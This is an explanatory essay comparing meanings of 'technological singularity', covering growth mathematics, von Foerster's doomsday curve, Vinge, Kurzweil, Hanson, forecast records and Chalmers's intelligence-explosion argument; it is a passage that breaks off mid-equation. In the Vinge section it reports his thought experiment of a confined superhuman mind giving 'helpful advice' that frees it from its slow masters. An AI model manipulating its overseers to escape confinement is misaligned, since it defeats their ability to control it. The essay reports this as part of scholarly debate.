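# The meanings of "technological singularity": intelligence explosion, posthuman modification, mind uploading, AI-completeness and Tipler's Omega Point compared

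## Where the word came from

People use "technological singularity" for at least five different events, each a break in history that technology would bring about. In an intelligence explosion, a machine repeatedly improves its own ability to make improvements, with each gain speeding up the next, until the result is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Posthuman modification means altering human bodies and brains until their capacities far exceed those of any present human. Mind uploading means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Cheap general AI would do any mental task that a human can do; computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if they think that solving it requires, or amounts to, building AI that general. The Omega Point, in a theory by the physicist Frank Tipler,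 is the final state of a collapsing universe, in which the total amount of information processing is infinite.

Some writers use the word more loosely to mean accelerating change, the claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially or faster. Others mean a prediction horizon, a date or event beyond which nobody can foresee the future. The word is older than all of these uses and comes from mathematics, where it has an exact meaning.

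### Infinities and horizons

A singularity of a function is a point where the function has no defined value or grows without limit. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It has no value at x = 0 but is defined everywhere else. If x is the time left until some date, the singularity falls on that date. A singularity in which a growing quantity reaches infinity at a definite moment is called a finite-time singularity.

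Physicists use "singularity" for a place where quantities in a theory become infinite. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the centre of a black hole is a singularity, and a universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would end in another. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there. Around the singularity in a black hole is an event horizon, a boundary from beyond which no signal can reach a given observer. The horizon limits what an outsider can learn, but nothing need become infinite there. Writers on technology have used "singularity" to draw on both ideas.

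Whether growth has a singular date depends on a single number. Take the equation

dX/dt = gX^p

where X is the thing that grows (a stock of knowledge, say, or a population), dX/dt is its rate of growth, g sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly present size feeds back into further growth. Start with X = 1 and g = 0.05 per year. If p is below 1, growth continues but loses pace relative to size; with p = 0.5 the solution is X = (1 + 0.025t)². If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, X = e^(0.05t). If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential; with p = 1.5 the solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.025t)², and the bracket shrinks to zero when t = 40.

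| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The middle column matters most for what follows, because so much talk of a singularity starts from exponential trends. Under exponential growth, X never becomes infinite. In this example it doubles about every 14 years, for ever, and after a thousand years it is enormous but still finite. The point where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards on ordinary graph paper depends on the scale of the drawing. The mathematics alone gives a date for a singularity only if p is above 1.

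Some economists reject such equations because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also reject p below 1, because the curve then starts from zero knowledge at a definite past date (40 years before the start, in the example). That leaves only the exponential. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replied that nobody has to assume a model holds for all time. A curve with a singularity may fit well for centuries and then stop applying before it reaches infinity.

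### Friday 13 November 2026

A real case is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a forecast of world population that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Their argument began with fruit flies in milk bottles. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so growth per head falls as numbers rise, and the population levels off. Human beings, however, can communicate and form coalitions. Von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that a larger human population would be better at warding off hazards and raising its own standard of living, so that growth per head would rise with numbers. They made it proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and left k for the data to settle. By least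 squares on 24 historical estimates they found k = 0.990. In terms of the growth equation above, p is then about 2, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also explained, and blow-up in finite time follows. The fitted curve was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t the calendar year. Since the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, worked out what this meant in practice: a doubling every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025.

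The curve fitted the historical estimates closely, with a typical deviation of about 7 percent, and the authors reckoned that Napoleon, with the figures available to him, could have predicted the singular date to within 30 years. The curve could not fix the exact day, because the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. According to extracts from a *Science* news story in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the centre of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), called the choice a joke.

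The table below sets the curve's values against the mid-year totals in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 0.92 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 0.89 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 1.13 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 | 1.57 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | 3.41 |

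For thirty years, the real population was ahead of the doomsday curve. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was wrong, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, also speaking to Gibbs, said the forecast began to fail around 1993.

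The growth rate had fallen below the formula's earlier. According to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), it peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent a year. The formula required only about 1.6 percent at that time. During the 1980s real growth averaged 1.7 percent, while the rate the formula required rose from 2.1 to 2.7. By 2020 the formula required 14 percent a year and the real rate was below 1. Because the population had started ahead of the curve, the total stayed close to it for years after the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working, and in 1990 the totals alone still seemed to support the forecast.

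By the time the date arrived, the prediction had clearly failed. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion for July 2026 and growth of 0.83 percent a year. Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster making no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. The curve would have failed even without that choice. Demographers pointed out soon after publication that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the formula crosses that limit in 2025.

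Von Foerster may not have minded. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and had trained as a magician. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports from his papers that he and his co-authors first wrote that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed the verb to "be squeezed". *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some limit to intervene. His text partly supports this reading. Its last part discusses a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population steady, and estimates that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

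Demographers who modelled births and deaths predicted population much more accurately than von Foerster's curve. In Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), Hannah Ritchie compared United Nations projections since 1968 with later estimates and found that most were off by 1 or 2 percent and none by more than 5. The projections rest on explicit assumptions about fertility and life expectancy, which demographers can revise when families get smaller. Von Foerster's formula could not account for such a change. Its singularity was good evidence that the trend would break before late 2026, but it gave no indication of what would replace it.

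### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word appeared in connection with technology two years before the doomsday paper. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's affairs could no longer go on in their familiar form.

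Later authors often present this as a saying of von Neumann's, but Ulam did not quote him directly, and the sentence does not make clear which of the two men used the word. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a specific kind of singularity, near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam did not explain whether the phrase was meant in this strict sense. The passage describes accelerating change and a point beyond which life as we know it could not continue, but it does not mention intelligent machines.

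Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought machines into the word's meaning. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will pass through a change that we can no more see into than we can see the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The comparison conflates the singularity with the horizon, which is what hides a black hole's centre from outside. Vinge also told the interviewer that he and von Neumann both expected a future nobody could know in advance, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology would make something smarter than a human.

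Vinge gave his fullest statement ten years after *Omni*, in a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user could fairly be called superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

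Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. They would also work on making better minds, in even less time. Vinge took this step from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one.

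Vinge considered that the singularity might never happen. Machine minds might be impossible in principle, as Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued, or single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, when engineers found that they could not automate the design of further improvements. But Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets someone else get there first. The essay relies heavily on this step from possible to inevitable, and the only bans it mentions come from fiction.

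Vinge also doubted that people could control superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and examining their results before using them. In response, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This example covers only what he called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running at high speed. Strong superhumanity would involve a different quality of thought, since a dog's mind would probably never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

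Vinge thought humans might go extinct after the singularity, and that this was perhaps not the worst outcome, since human-level minds might instead survive as components of larger ones. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors by amplifying their own intelligence, which he believed would be easier to achieve than pure AI. Even then, a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had once been.

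Sandberg observed that Vinge's essay uses the term in several senses. Vinge starts from the acceleration of technological progress and says the creation of superhuman minds will cause the coming change. He describes the change as a runaway and calls it exponential, though an exponential has no singular date. Science-fiction writers encounter it as "an opaque wall across the future", which is a prediction horizon, and beyond it lies a "Post-Human era". Vinge says in one place that the essence of the singularity is superhumanity and in another that it is the intellectual runaway. Superhumanity could occur without a runaway, since a drug or an implant might make a few people cleverer than anyone before them without enabling them to make anyone cleverer still. Vinge did not count acceleration alone, which is all that Ulam's sentence contains, as a singularity. He thought that without superhuman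 minds, it would leave us with a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed.

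## Accelerating change and the limit of prediction

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives acceleration a larger part than Vinge did, and treats superhuman intelligence as one of its results.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress in every evolutionary process, biological or technological, grows exponentially because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage builds on. When a process proves worthwhile, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. Any one technique eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to take over, as he thinks has happened four times in computing, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019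 and another technology to continue the exponential growth.

He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. Measured at the rate of progress in 2000, the first 25 years of this century would bring a hundred years of progress, and the whole century about 20,000. (These figures apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. With continuous doubling, the first hundred years of progress would take about 30 years, and the century would bring about 15,000.) The bigger problem is that progress in general has no unit, so the rate has to be estimated from a list of milestones that somebody has chosen.

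Change in computing can at least be measured. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards, which means growth was faster than exponential. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

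In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derived such a curve from simple assumptions. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and t time. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is the growth equation with p = 1, so W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then supposed that the resources spent on computing, N, also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that they multiply the rate at which knowledge accumulates:

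dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

The growth rate relative to W is no longer constant but rises exponentially. The solution, with A a constant, is

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is double-exponential growth, in which W never becomes infinite. Suppose W starts at 1 and grows at 5 percent a year, and the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year. After 40 years W is about 21, compared with 7.4 under plain exponential growth. After a century it is 8.6 million, compared with 148.

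Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to his machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time implied | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years | |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one human brain for $1,000 |
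| 2037 | 10²¹ | 9 months | one human brain for a cent |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months | ten billion human brains for $1,000 |

Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that modelling each connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. His curve is so steep that a thousandfold error moves the first milestone only from 2023 to about 2031, which may be why he is so confident about dates. But the curve covers only hardware, and a thinking machine also needs software.

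Kurzweil's best-known predictions are that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He has made both repeatedly, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The 2045 date is a threshold he chose on a smooth curve, and he accepts that growth in his equations stays finite throughout. He thinks the change would look like a rupture only to people whose own minds had not grown with it.

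Like the economists, Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity, in his case because matter and energy seem to be finite. But avoiding infinity depends on the resources N growing at a fixed exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge, and Sandberg asked why they should. If better knowledge made the economy richer, and the extra wealth went into more computers, N would rise with W. In the simplest case, where N is proportional to W, p becomes 2 and the finite-time singularity returns.

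Kurzweil's second derivation, based on the value of networks, uses the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W, which again gives a double exponential. If ln W is replaced by its square, however, W reaches infinity in a finite time. Data on forty-nine machines are hardly enough to distinguish between the two equations.

### Other curves through the same history

Exponential growth is also hard to distinguish from the beginning of an S-shaped curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, follows

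dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is a ceiling and r sets the pace. When X is 1 percent of the ceiling, its growth rate relative to its size is still 99 percent of what it was at the start. At 10 percent of the ceiling it is 90 percent. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at the halfway point, and slows from then on. Someone with data only from the early part could fit an exponential very well and have no idea where the ceiling was.

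The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to the history of the universe. He collected turning points in evolution and technology from a variety of sources, and assumed that each had raised the complexity of the world by an amount inversely proportional to the wait for the next one. According to Sandberg, the best fit put the present about halfway up the curve. If that is right, change is now about as fast as it will ever be. Kurzweil replotted the same milestones and concluded that the pace of major shifts was doubling every decade. In a 2006 reply, Modis attacked Kurzweil's methods and the general assumption of acceleration. He also questioned whether the data were independent, because lists that agree provide little more evidence than a single list if their compilers learned history from the same books.

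Kurzweil and Modis also both relied on milestones that people remember. Sandberg warned that we have more information about recent times, that events close to us seem more dramatic, and that a compiler can easily pick points to suit an expectation, intentionally or not. Suppose important inventions had arrived at a steady rate for ten thousand years, and a historian picked ten from the first nine thousand years, ten from the next nine hundred, and ten from the last hundred. The average gaps would be 900, 90 and 10 years, and the chart would show an acceleration produced entirely by the choice of events. Modis's curve is as vulnerable to this bias as Kurzweil's, because his rule automatically treats closely spaced recent milestones as large jumps.

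Other attempts have produced quite different dates. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to devise an equation for the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thinking, and these dates converge on 2053. D. J. LePoire fitted a logistic curve to the progress of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, which would place the singularity in physics about a century ago.

Using economic output avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to decide which inventions were important. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found that a combination of three exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, was a good fit for estimates of world product covering two million years. A hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster had fitted to population, was a worse fit. The doubling times of the three modes were about 224,000,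 909 and 6.3 years. Within each mode the growth rate stays roughly constant, and a change of mode takes less time than one doubling of the old economy.

If a singularity is an abrupt change to a much faster way of growing, Hanson's history therefore already contains two, the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to roughly nine to sixteen days. Each earlier mode multiplied world product by a few hundred before the next took over, and from that pattern Hanson thought a new mode might appear within a century. He said that the evidence suggested this only "weakly", and two transitions could hardly support a stronger claim.

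The data are also poor. Hanson relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad De Long, as Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes, and De Long compiled them from estimates of past population and crude guesses at output per head. The recent figures are much better, but they fit less well. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of over 11 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run accelerating trend. This lag might be the top of an S-curve, or a pause like earlier ones that ended in a burst of innovation.

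The three curves fit much the same past but predict very different futures. Kurzweil's keeps steepening, Modis's begins to flatten, and Hanson's stays exponential until something new changes the growth mode. Fitting them more carefully will not show which is right. That requires an account of the mechanism, like the one von Foerster's critics had when they modelled births and deaths.

### Whether anyone could foresee the behaviour of a smarter mind

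Kurzweil described life after 2045, but others use "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the text of the NASA talk, called it a point where "our models must be discarded". On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated a modest version of this idea from a strong one. The modest version is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that the future after a superhuman intelligence arrives is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to be at least as intelligent to know what it will do, just as you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know its next move.

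The chess example counts against that conclusion. A beginner playing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. The stronger the machine, the less he knows about its moves and the more confidently he can predict the result, because he knows its goal and knows that it is very good at achieving it. The rules of chess fix that goal, but outside chess somebody has to find out what the goal is, and if nobody can, the result can't be predicted this way. The argument therefore holds for particular actions but fails for outcomes when the goal is known.

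In 1998 Hanson organised an exchange about Vinge's idea, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, since it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not merely that we have little of it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one, because nobody could tell which present actions lead to which. Vinge himself had written that we are free to set the initial conditions, as a small push decides how an avalanche starts, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. This advice makes sense only if people can foresee some of the consequences.

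Bostrom thought that some features of the world after the arrival of superintelligence could be predicted. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such minds competed, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that the builders of the first superintelligence could influence its values, and that its technology would be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit those values. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it is built. Each would lead towards a different end state, and the world would eventually reach one of them.

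This supplies what the chess example lacked, a way of knowing the goal. But it depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it others. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would produce it, or imagine what living there would be like. Bostrom accepted that posthumans could be incomprehensible to us in this way, but denied that this would stop us predicting much of what they do.

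In his replies, Vinge softened his claim to say that progress after superhuman intelligence would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. He wrote that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested so. He had come to take seriously the possibility of a mind whose conscious part was not much deeper than a human's but whose intuition was extraordinary, and people could imagine a good deal about such a mind. His own intuition still favoured the strong claim, though he said he had no "killer argument" for it. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" was keeping clever people from thinking beyond a certain point. Vinge answered that if the change came gradually, thinking about what superhumans would be like was a matter of life and death.

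### Forecasts scored in 2026

Recent forecasts of AI progress show how badly prediction can go before any horizon is reached. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

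| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
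| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

The last row has the largest error, about 28 years. Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

These errors are large, but nearly all are in the same direction, so a forecaster can correct for them. Todd identified two causes of his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scores. Progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had fixed both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment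 by now.

Forecasters can also expect too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. A forecaster who had slowed the scenario by a quarter would have done well. No such adjustment could help at a real prediction horizon, where all forecasters would do equally badly.

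Some systems do have prediction horizons that one can calculate. In a chaotic system, such as a market model by Hamacher that Sandberg describes, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every year, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about ten years. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI progress, and Todd's figures don't provide one. They also don't test Vinge's strong claim, because they concern what people could foresee before superintelligence, not after it.

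Forecasters are improving as well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In a summer 2026 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. If a prediction horizon exists, then, its distance depends on the forecaster, whether human or AI.

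Anyone who wants to steer events, as Bostrom did, needs a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts what will follow from a given action. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

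## The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, whose argument Vinge had borrowed, was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
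2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is hard to fault up to step 3, but step 4 does not follow. Even if a machine can design one better machine, an explosion needs a long series of such improvements, with each new machine able to design the next, and Good gave no reason why the series should continue. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

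The words "any human" leave another gap in the definition, because no single person can design a modern computer. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still do worse than the thousands of engineers whose combined work produced it. Software is easy to copy, so it may well be possible to turn one such machine into a whole research department soon afterwards, but that depends on how much computing power each copy needs, which is an empirical question.

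### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply the missing steps. David Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, and he wanted to show exactly what an opponent would have to deny. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
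3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

It follows that there will be superintelligence, which he defines as AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He cautiously allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the others, whereas Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial. Vinge had argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Chalmers leaves that open, so a treaty that permanently stopped AI research would not refute his argument.

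To support premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The best-known objections come from philosophers and mathematicians who think the mind is more than a computer. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose appealed to Gödel's theorem, which sets limits on what any formal system can prove. Hubert Dreyfus denied that human thinking consists of following rules. Chalmers replies that the premise doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer program. If the brain relies on an exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use it too.

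John Searle and Ned Block objected that a machine might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. This seems fair here, because a machine that can design a better machine will have the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that a non-physical mind acts on the brain in a way nobody could reproduce. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for this strong form.

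Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods of creating intelligence are hard to improve. Chalmers remarks that improving sexual reproduction would not give us cleverer babies, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But a learning algorithm can be improved and then trained for longer, and Chalmers calls such a method extendible. An opponent could answer that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence, or at the limit of what humans can create. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit lay exactly at our level.

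### Whether each step leads to the next

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Suppose the first AI to surpass its creators, AI₁, does so by an amount δ. If AI₁ and each of its successors can create an AI that surpasses it by at least δ, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

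He acknowledges that the thesis could fail through diminishing returns. If a 10 percent gain in one generation yielded only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every generation of machines would be better than the last. But the gains would total only about 21 percent however many generations there were, which is too little to count as an explosion.

Chalmers answers that even among humans, small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design. Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on decades of work in mathematical logic, and one large return near the human level doesn't show that returns remain large for dozens of generations. Chalmers does reduce the burden of proof somewhat, since his thesis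 needs to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as superintelligence requires.

Some critics doubted that the argument refers to anything measurable. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had presented the argument in a talk without defining any of his levels of AI. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans, and it assumes a common scale of intelligence. The apparent rate of progress depends on that scale. If successive generations of machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, replacing each score x with 1 − 1/x gives 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and progress seems to be coming to a halt. Chalmers accepts that any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that agree with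 our ordinary judgements of intelligence.

Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It needs an ability, G, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also needs another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. If programming explodes and scientific reasoning rises with it, scientific reasoning explodes too. Chalmers thinks this link is more plausible for science than for happiness. This version avoids Pigliucci's objection, but it doesn't justify assuming that an explosion in programming would increase everything else people care about.

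### Speed

Nothing in Chalmers's premises requires the machines to think faster. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines of fixed intelligence run at ever higher speeds. Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the speed argument in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years, so suppose that it doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are themselves computer programs, the first doubling takes two years. They now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

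2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster, and about two minutes remain. This is a true finite-time singularity, with p = 2 in the growth equation.

The weak point is the assumption that the whole two years is spent thinking. Engineers also have to build factories and make and test chips, and faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as heating a furnace. Suppose that six months of each cycle cannot be shortened. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months each. Progress ends up four times as fast as before, but it is exponential and never reaches a singularity. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and gave up the argument from hardware trends.

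Either explosion could happen without the other, but their effects would be very different. If every generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and takes two years to build, an AI a hundred times as intelligent as the first arrives after 49 generations, or 98 years. If each generation also works twice as fast as the last, all 49 take less than four years. Chalmers uses a similar example. He accepts that physical limits would keep both intelligence and speed finite, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

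The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a more careful model eleven years before Yudkowsky. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the researchers are a community that consists partly of machines. Its members make computers cheaper, and a fixed yearly budget then buys more machines to join them. Let C be the effective size of the community, L the logarithm of the computing power that a dollar buys, R the yearly budget and A a constant. In its simplest form the model is

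dL/dt = AC and dC/dt = Re^L

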